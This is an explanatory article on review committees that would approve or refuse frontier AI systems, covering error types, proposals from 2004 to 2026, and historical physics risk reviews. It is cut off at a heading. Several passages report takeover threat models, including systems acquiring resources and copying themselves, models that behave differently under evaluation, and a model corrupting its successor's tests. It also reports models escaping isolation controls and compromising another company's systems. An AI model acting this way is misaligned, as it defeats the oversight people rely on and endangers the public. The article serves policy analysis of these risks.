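# Committees to judge whether a new AI system is safe enough to run, and how groups judge existential risk

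## The decision a safety committee would have to make

A review committee for artificial intelligence (AI) examines a proposed AI system and decides whether its developer may run it. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed such committees since 2004. Today the proposals mostly concern "frontier" models, the most capable systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and then by trial and error, and they can write software, do research and operate computers with little supervision.

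The case for a committee rests on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this could happen. Developers train a system with a reward signal that captures their intentions imperfectly, and the system ends up pursuing a goal they did not want. To achieve it, the system acquires money, allies and access to other computers, perhaps copying itself as computer worms do, until people can no longer intervene. Bengio and colleagues think this could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

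In the simplest case, a developer wants to run a new system and gives the committee the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, records of how the system behaved in training, and a description of the safeguards. The developer may also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The committee then approves the system, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as restricting who can use it or having someone monitor everything it does. Something close to this already happens inside companies. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in 2025, it explained that its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

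If a committee cannot tell whether a system is dangerous, its decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues want the developer to carry it. They reject the presumption that a powerful system is safe until someone shows otherwise, because testers can easily miss problems. Under their rule, the committee would refuse a system that it would approve on the same evidence if it presumed safety.

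### Before training, before internal use, before release

"Running" a system can mean training it, using it inside the company or releasing it to customers, and a developer could need a verdict before each. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news article, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and regards the start of internal use as a large change in risk.

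Before training, the committee has only a plan to judge, so it must forecast what the finished system will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues point out that new abilities appear without anyone programming them and are often discovered only after deployment. Training also lasts long enough for a committee to rule on it more than once. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and error.

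Internal use begins when the developer makes the system available only within its own organisation, which is roughly how *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines "internal deployment". By then a model exists and people can test it. For its Astra models, OpenAI introduced a compulsory evaluation of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) before broader use by staff. The committee has the most evidence at release, including weeks or months of experience with the system inside the company. Most people would also expect a safety check at release, because that is when cars and toys are checked.

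Testing an AI model just before sale can be too late. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before sale works when the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful model can harm outsiders before its release, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may itself pursue goals nobody intended, possibly even during training. METR adds that training is the hardest step to undo. A company can withdraw a public product or stop using a model internally, and the risk from that use stops. But once the company has trained the model, thieves can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model), whatever the company decides next.

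Part of this has since happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that during an internal evaluation, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The gap between a system's first internal use and its release varies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2 for coding and other work while the company had no plan to release it. A committee that ruled only on releases would not have reviewed that system.

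Systems used only inside a company can also affect the safety of later releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model that helps to train its successor could corrupt the training data or the tests, and that the damage could compound from one generation to the next. A committee that inspected only the successor, at release, would have had no chance to catch the original fault.

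Kwon and Casper trace the neglect of internal use to product law, where a company's duties begin when it enters the market. Some recent rules also cover internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both expect the developer itself to review its safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively".

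An earlier verdict can prevent more harm, but the committee has less information when it decides. Asking for a verdict at all three points could help, but only if someone can say when a system has become a new one. Kwon and Casper doubt that anyone can for internal systems, because engineers continuously retrain them and connect them to other software, with no release date to mark a version. A committee that approved a model in March may find in June that the company is running a rather different system under the same name.

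### Two ways to be wrong

A committee can make two kinds of mistake. It can judge a dangerous system safe enough to run (wrongful approval) or refuse to let a safe system run (wrongful refusal).

| Verdict | The system is in fact safe enough | The system is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Correct approval. People get the benefits; the cost is the delay and expense of the review. | Wrongful approval. At worst, extinction or a permanent loss of control, with nobody able to put it right. |
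| **Refuse** | Wrongful refusal. People lose the benefits or wait longer for them, the developer loses its investment, and a rival may take the lead. | Correct refusal. The developer bears a loss and the public escapes a catastrophe, unless thieves take the model or someone else builds a similar one. |

The lower left cell, refusing a safe system, tends to get too little attention. Bengio and colleagues, who want much stricter control of AI, also say that well-managed AI could help to cure diseases, raise living standards and protect ecosystems. If a safe system would have brought an effective treatment two years sooner, refusing it does irreversible harm, because some patients who could have been saved will die in those two years.

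Governments also raise a strategic argument against refusal. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters". If Bessent is right, refusal could itself raise the danger by handing the lead to a less careful developer. But his argument is a prediction about China's conduct and has nothing to do with the system under review. It applies equally to refusing a safe system and refusing a dangerous one, so the committee cannot use it to tell them apart.

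A wrongful refusal can also be corrected, whereas an approval that ends in extinction cannot. If the committee refuses a safe system, the developer can return with better evidence, and the loss is mostly time. This is a reason to accept many wrongful refusals to avoid one wrongful approval. There is still a limit, because a committee that refused everything would never approve a dangerous system but would be useless. How many wrongful refusals the committee accepts depends on its acceptance threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still approve a system.

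Both errors are hard to see from outside. If the committee refuses a safe system, nobody runs it, so nobody learns that it was safe. If the committee approves a dangerous system, a year may pass without incident because the system has not yet had an opportunity to cause harm, and during that year it looks the same as a safe one.

### Why licensing a drug is easier

Drug regulators face the same two errors, since they can keep a good medicine from patients or let a harmful one through. But they have resources that a committee on existential risk would lack, including data. A clinical trial gives the drug to hundreds or thousands of people and records what happens to them, and the regulator can compare the result with the record of earlier drugs. There are no past extinctions from AI to count, so the committee has to reason from indirect evidence, chiefly tests of what a model can do. Bengio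 and colleagues note that these tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A slightly different setting, or some extra training, may bring the ability out.

Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced model may behave differently when it is being evaluated. A drug's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug. In its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI treats the rigour of aviation and nuclear power as a goal, but concedes that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to reach.

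Regulators also learn from their mistakes. When a drug turns out to injure people, they withdraw it and tighten the next trial. AI developers can do this too, as long as the mistakes are small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured, and suspended access. It then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited use. This is good evidence that experience improves safety checks, but people can only learn this way if they survive the failure, which they would not do in an existential catastrophe.

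Experts also disagree about extreme AI risks. *Managing extreme AI risks*, a consensus paper by 25 authors, describes in its abstract a "lack of consensus" about how such risks arise and how to manage them. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, from September 2026, gives a small sample of expert views. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist, compared the withheld model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks remain. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health, said that slowing down "isn't the point" and asked for regulation led by governments. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, wanted independent oversight but worried that companies would capture it. Comments from a handful of volunteers cannot show how opinion divides across the field, but these show that experts can welcome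 the same decision and disagree about what should follow from it.

Few people outside the companies can settle such disagreements. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before trials start, whereas outsiders know only what a developer chooses to tell them about an internal AI system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise finds that policymakers and the public are poorly equipped to measure the risks. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can build the necessary expertise quickly. The people who know a system best will therefore tend to be those who built it.

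In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources and reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders want training of new models to stop entirely, according to the report. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point as METR, telling Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

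Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026).

### How likely, and how much is too much

To decide whether a system is safe enough, a committee would have to make a factual estimate of how likely running it is to lead to catastrophe, and a value judgment about how much risk a developer may impose and on whom.

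Suppose two members of a committee agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. One would accept that risk for the sake of faster medical research. The other holds that no company may expose eight billion people to any such risk without their consent, however large the benefit. They disagree about which risks are acceptable, so further tests of the model won't settle the argument. Now suppose both members set the limit at one in a million, but one estimates that the risk is above it and the other that it is below. Better evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, so the committee needs knowledge of neural networks, computer security or risk analysis.

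Expertise helps only with the factual question. Someone who has studied how models learn for twenty years may predict what a model will do better than a passer-by, but has no greater right to decide how much danger the passer-by should live with. Much of the risk also falls on people who have no contact with the developer and may gain little from the system, and on later generations, who cannot be asked. METR objects to secret development partly because it puts the public at risk without their knowledge or consent.

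In practice the two questions are hard to keep apart. A member who thinks refusal would be a disaster may sincerely interpret ambiguous test results more favourably. Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves a value judgement, since a stricter standard of proof means fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals. A committee can limit the confusion by stating its estimate of the probability separately from its verdict, so that readers can see whether a refusal came from a high estimate of the danger or a low tolerance for it.

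Bengio and colleagues would have governments set the limit on risk and developers show that they stay within it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, lets developers set the limit themselves. Under its fourth commitment, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with development, sale or use. Their technical knowledge helps them judge whether a model meets the criteria, but it gives them no special standing to decide how much risk is acceptable.

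## Committees that have been proposed, from 2004 to 2026

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, asked Congress to consider creating a federal catastrophic risks assessment board. Scientists in specified fields, such as high-energy physics, would have to submit their projects to the board, which would forbid any it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. To decide whether a risk was "undue", the board would have to both estimate the risk and judge how much risk is acceptable. Congress never created the board. The closest it has come is a 2022 law that requires federal agencies to assess global catastrophic risks but gives nobody power over research.

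### Borrowing from medicine and biology

Institutional review boards at universities and hospitals examine planned studies on people before they begin and can refuse them. In about 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed similar boards for AI in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. AI experts with extra training in ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned "narrow" AI, which does one job such as sorting mail, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could solve problems of any kind at a roughly human level or above. Narrow work could go ahead, but the authorities could impose anything from supervision to funding limits to a complete ban on the rest.

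Sorting projects by whether they were AGI research was more useful then than it is now. A frontier model can write software, translate Chinese and answer medical questions, so a board today would probably put every frontier developer's work in the AGI group. Someone would still have to choose between supervision and a ban. Yampolskiy and Fox hold that AGI research is unethical without careful safety design in advance. A board could check for that design, but their principle doesn't specify how much is enough.

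*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes in more detail how such a committee could work. Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration, compared the US committees that oversee research on people, on animals and on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have combined artificially). Jordan chose the last of these, the institutional biosafety committee, as the best model because it also deals with very uncertain science. Biologists sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and the committee reviews the higher-risk groups more closely.

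Jordan sorts AI in the same way. Group 1 systems, such as a game that adjusts to its player, pose no threat to anyone's welfare or decision-making, and the developer only has to notify the local committee. Group 2 systems could do limited harm if nobody prevents it in time. Jordan's examples include autocorrect that weakens people's own writing. The local committee must approve group 2 work before it starts. Group 3 systems could interfere significantly with people's decisions or welfare. Group 4 systems, such as a superintelligence that copies itself beyond anyone's control, could do irreparable harm, and countermeasures are still a distant prospect. Serious projects in groups 3 and 4 would also go to a federal committee, as would any system without dependable off switches.

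Each local committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in AI, including one person from outside the institution. As systems become more capable, one member would speak for the AI, much as vets do for laboratory animals. The committee would judge only the harm that a particular project might do, leaving aside whether AI research is worthwhile in general.

Jordan's proposed federal committee had a precedent in the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the part of the biosafety system that most resembled a committee on existential risk. For years, its 15 members held public hearings on individual projects that raised special concern. In April 2019, a few months before Jordan's paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health ended that role and gave the committee a broader brief to discuss new technologies.

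The local committees suit frontier AI less well. Jordan counted 11,913 institutional review boards and 1,362 biosafety committees in 2019, so local committees can handle many small projects. But frontier AI comes from a handful of companies that fund their own work, while the main US rules on human research apply to studies that federal agencies sponsor. Jordan accepts that a federal AI committee would need explicit authority from Congress.

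### A board inside the developer

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, describes the choices an AI company faces in setting up its own committee, without prescribing one design. The company has to settle what the board is responsible for, whether it is legally part of the company, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. For example, a board might oversee the release of models or only advise the company's directors.

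The company therefore decides what triggers a review, what question the board answers and how much power the board has. A company board is the easiest committee to create, because it needs no new law, and also the easiest to abolish, unless the company has legally given up the power to do so.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government has taken control of it and merged it into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this, but proposes, among other measures, a board with the power, under an act of Congress, to permit or forbid the project's main steps.

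The project's engineers would need the board's permission before the main phase of training, before the further training that follows it, and before anyone used the model internally. They would also need it to give the model access to more data, computers or other systems. At every checkpoint they would present a safety case, which the board would have to approve by a supermajority, meaning more than a bare majority. A simple majority could be enough for decisions that the board could easily reverse, such as a change to the reporting rules.

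The members would be civilians with the technical competence to judge a safety case. For appointments, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The US President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, whereas the nuclear board makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but can reject.

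In addition to the checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The President could also order a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A board that followed its rule strictly would have to refuse such models, so Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that pauses are likely. For the most advanced systems, the result could in practice be a moratorium until the science improves.

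The board would also decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement that technical expertise does not qualify its members to make. Senate confirmation gives the board some democratic authority, but only indirectly.

### Treaties, and a ban until scientists agree

A US board would have no authority over laboratories in other countries. In 2013 the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed a treaty on dangerous emerging technologies, including AI, with an international body of experts. If the experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, the treaty would oblige states to regulate it or even prohibit it temporarily. No such treaty exists. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) counted regulation among the most promising options for the medium term, but for the long term they put more hope in the design of the systems themselves.

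The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have much more power. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else, but would not restrict developers of narrow AI. MAGIC would have no competing companies' systems to judge. But it would both build and judge its own systems, so someone inside it would still need the authority to stop its engineers.

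In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the Superintelligence Statement. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

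The signatories did not name anyone to certify that consensus. One option would be a poll, but the result would depend on whom the pollster counted as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that machine-learning researchers in general give lower estimates of the risk than people who work directly on AI safety. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with them strongly predicted how respondents saw the risk. A poll of everyone who publishes on machine learning could therefore find a consensus well before a poll of safety researchers did.

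A standing panel could instead report how far scientists agree. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Someone would still have to judge what risk is acceptable, by deciding how much agreement is "broad" and whether a minority of, say, 15% who expect disaster is small enough to ignore.

Wilson's treaty and the Superintelligence Statement both rely on expert agreement, but the treaty would allow research until experts find reason for concern, while the statement would keep its ban until they agree that the work is safe. If experts stay as divided as they are now, this default may affect the outcome more than which experts are chosen.

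### What governments and companies are doing

The European Union has already written a scientific panel of independent experts into law, in its AI Act. In June 2025 the European Commission invited applications for 60 places on the panel. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began in August 2026. The panel cannot restrict or withdraw a model itself, and developers do not need its approval before a release.

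China has had something closer to Jordan's model since December 2023, when its trial measures on science and technology ethics review took effect. Institutions whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including experts in ethics and law and members from outside the institution. The committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. For activities on an official list, the authorities then arrange a second review by at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with safety or health risks, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically on AI ethics.

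The second review is a real check on the institution's own committee. But the criteria come from general research ethics, and the list does not single out loss of control over a very capable model. The experts could receive a frontier system because of its autonomy or its influence on the public, and answer those questions properly without estimating the risk of extinction.

British MPs have drawn attention to several powers that a review committee would need and the government lacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including that developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, that controls on training and internal use are insufficient, and that nobody has adequate powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier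 models, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. The MPs point out that this arrangement does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if public and company assessments of its safety differ. They want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision.

In September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to the MPs that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles in Parliament, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He wants independent experts to check whether developers are managing risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and wants people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. He called this the start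 of a conversation that would continue during Britain's presidency of the G20. None of the four principles names a body with the power to order a halt.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, the companies were hoping to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

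李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* describes SAFA's tasks more fully. SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, as a US government centre already does. None of these tasks would let SAFA refuse a model, so as planned it would improve the evidence but not rule on whether a model is safe enough to run.

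Hassabis modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. SAFA would have less power than FINRA. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company could presumably leave SAFA if it disliked a standard.

| Proposal or body | What triggers review | Who decides | Question | Power | Status |
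|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's federal board (2004) | A project in a specified field | Federal board | Is there an undue risk to human survival? | Forbid the project | Never created |
| AI research review boards (about 2012) | Any AI research proposal | AI experts with ethics training | Is it narrow AI, or might it lead to AGI? | Supervision, funding limits or a ban | Proposal |
| Wilson's treaty body (2013) | A worrying line of research | International experts | Is there a reasonable level of concern? | Oblige states to regulate or suspend the research | No treaty |
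| Biosafety-style committees (2019) | The project's risk group | At least seven local members; a federal committee for serious cases | What harm could this project do? | Approve, or pass to the federal committee | Proposal |
| Company ethics board (2023) | The company chooses | The company chooses | The company chooses | Advisory or binding | Guide for companies |
| MAGIC (2023) | Any advanced AI development | Consortium of states | Can the consortium develop it safely? | Sole right to develop; ban elsewhere | Proposal |
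| Board of a centralised US project (2025) | Training, internal use, wider permissions | Civilian technical experts | Does the safety case hold? | Binding approval or refusal | Proposal |
| Superintelligence Statement (2025) | Any development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Do scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and does the public support it? | Ban until both conditions hold | Public appeal |
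| EU scientific panel | Suspected EU-level risk | Independent experts, then the Commission | Does the model pose a concrete risk? | Panel alerts; Commission can restrict | In law |
| Chinese ethics committees | Ethically sensitive research | At least seven members; further experts for listed work | Is the research ethically acceptable? | Approve, amend or refuse | In force since 2023 |
| UK Commons report (2026) | Release, training and internal use | Government, accountable to Parliament | Is the risk acceptable to society? | Would include power to halt | Under discussion |
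| SAFA (2026) | Deployment of a frontier model | Industry body | Does the developer meet common standards? | Standards and audits; no reported veto | Planned |

### Does review help rivals?

If a committee delays one developer for six months, a less careful one may build the same system first. Bessent makes the same objection about countries when he argues that the United States cannot pause because China will not. The objection would apply even to a committee that always judged systems correctly, because the harm comes from what others do while the developer waits.

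Its strength depends on how likely the rival is to run a similar system and how dangerous that system would be. Suppose running a system now carries a probability *p* of catastrophe. If the committee refuses it, a rival runs a similar system with probability *q*, and that system carries a probability *r* of catastrophe. Refusal leaves a risk of *q* × *r*, so it makes the world safer if *q* × *r* is less than *p*.

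As an example with invented figures, suppose *p* is 2% and *r* is 5%. If *q* is 30%, refusal leaves a risk of 1.5% and is the safer choice. If *q* is 60%, refusal leaves a risk of 3% and approval is safer. This calculation favours the objection, because it assumes that approving the first developer stops the rival from doing anything dangerous. If the rival would go ahead in either case, approval mostly adds a second danger to the one the rival already poses.

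Wilson's treaty and MAGIC are both meant to address the objection by reducing *q*. If every state regulates the same research, a developer can't gain by moving abroad, and a ban on all outside development would leave MAGIC without legal rivals. The logic is good, but it depends on the major powers joining and on catching violations, so the argument becomes one about whether such a treaty is feasible.

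Hastings-Woodhouse's project would remove competition among American companies, but not competition from foreign rivals. Anthropic's safety policy, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it, whereas a single project could apply one set of limits. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate division to follow foreign rivals' progress and prepare for diplomacy, and wants researchers to develop ways of verifying a future agreement, perhaps through controls in AI chips. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that uncontrolled AI could endanger humanity whichever country built it. This is a good reply to the view that winning the race is safety in itself, but a weaker one to the view that the rival's system would be worse, which is a claim about *r*.

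Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. The proposed safety cases and supermajority votes are partly meant to resist that pressure, by making it harder for a majority worried about being overtaken to approve a system. But the members would still know what the rival was doing, and that could affect how they interpret the evidence.

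Yampolskiy and Fox cite the 1975 Asilomar conference in California as a precedent. Biologists there agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, including a ban on some experiments. According to Yampolskiy and Fox, scientists have largely kept to the rules, though they could have gained an edge by breaking them. This is some evidence that competitors can restrain themselves. But the rules allowed most of the research to continue under containment, and the authorities relaxed them within a few years. Accepting a committee's refusal would be much harder for a frontier developer, which might have to write off an enormous investment.

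The British MPs acknowledge that companies based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British power to halt could keep a system off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from training one. SAFA would cover three of the leading developers together, so none of them would fall behind the other two by meeting its standards. But 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments.

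The leading companies may be more willing to accept shared limits than the objection assumes. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken directly with leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in AI had told him intervention was needed. If each company would slow down only if the others did too, a common review would help them all slow down. Still, private remarks to a prime minister are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a refusal.

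### Which work would need approval?

A committee also needs a rule for which projects it reviews. Jordan's risk groups show why this is difficult. A project belongs in group 4 if it could do irreparable harm, but the committee is supposed to find out whether it could. A developer who sincerely thinks a system is harmless will put it in group 1 and only notify the committee. Jordan suggests manuals with clear categories, which would help with familiar systems but much less with new ones.

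The computing power used in training is easier to measure, and the developer can estimate it in advance. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that its relationship to performance is not well understood, and that better algorithms also make models more capable.

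Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that engineers report at regular intervals, whenever they have increased "effective" computing power (which also counts improvements in algorithms) by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand. The companies' own rules at the time used factors of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. The list of abilities can catch a model that stays below the computing limit, but only after someone has noticed the ability.

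The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping a project. Mistakes about which projects are covered would therefore do much less harm, since the developer of a harmless project that crossed the lower threshold would have to file a report but could continue.

### Who would trust the committee?

Jordan lists ways earlier review boards went wrong. Powerful interests captured some, and others became political or filled with members who thought alike. Where boards lacked resources or a proper appeals process, some frustrated researchers deliberately ignored the rules. Jordan's remedies include the outside member and a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials. Developers may object that a register would expose trade secrets, but Jordan replies that drug companies have registered their trials and still protected their secrets.

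A board with binding power over the most capable AI could also become too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to technical safety, so that it could halt a system but could not decide how the country used one or whether to negotiate with a rival. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and leave the decision to the board. The project's auditors could then at least see whether the board had approved a system despite a high estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the line between safety and strategy is not sharp, because worry about competitors can change how much risk the members will tolerate.

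A more obvious problem with SAFA is that the companies it would assess are setting it up. 李 names Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their lists. Independent advisers would make SAFA's standards more credible but could not force companies to follow them. Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could shut out competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

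Independent testing has a similar weakness if the developer controls what the public sees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Experts inside the laboratories, as Burnham suggested, would see more than outsiders. But to warn anyone else, they would need the right to publish their findings, or at least to report them to someone with the power to act.

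## Earlier panels on a danger to the whole world: the atomic bomb and particle colliders

Physicists have had to judge several times whether an experiment could destroy the world. The three best-documented cases are the first atomic bomb test in 1945; the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which started up near New York in 2000; and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up near Geneva in 2008. In all three cases, the reviewers found no real danger and the experiment went ahead.

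### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The first atomic bomb would briefly create higher temperatures than anyone had produced on Earth. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, considered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would heat the surrounding air, which might make more nitrogen fuse, until the reaction had consumed the atmosphere. They had a similar worry about the hydrogen in seawater.

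No separate committee examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physicists on the bomb project did the calculations, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They argued that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), they also admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction would spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They thought more work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

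Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leader of the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because a bomb could not plausibly create the conditions for such a catastrophe. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

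Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account. If so, a leader of the project believed that the test had barely met his threshold for acceptable risk, while the physicists who had studied the problem thought the catastrophe could not happen. The misunderstanding made no difference only because Compton had set his limit high enough. If he had set it at one in a million, a number that nobody had calculated would have been a reason to cancel the test.

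The work was also secret, so outside physicists could not check it. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), the government had still not made the question public in 1946. Nine years after the first test, Los Alamos physicists working on a different bomb left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of its ingredients, and so underestimated the power of the "Castle Bravo" explosion by a factor of three (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*). This mistake does not cast much doubt on the work on the atmosphere, where the physics was simpler and the conclusion less sensitive to detail, but both calculations depended on knowing which nuclear reactions mattered.

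Secrecy continued in peacetime. After the Bevalac accelerator opened in California in 1974, an internal committee considered whether the machine could create an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter that would destroy the Earth. According to *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, a conference abstract, the committee judged the possibility remote and let the experiments proceed. The next such review was public.

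### Four physicists and the strangelet

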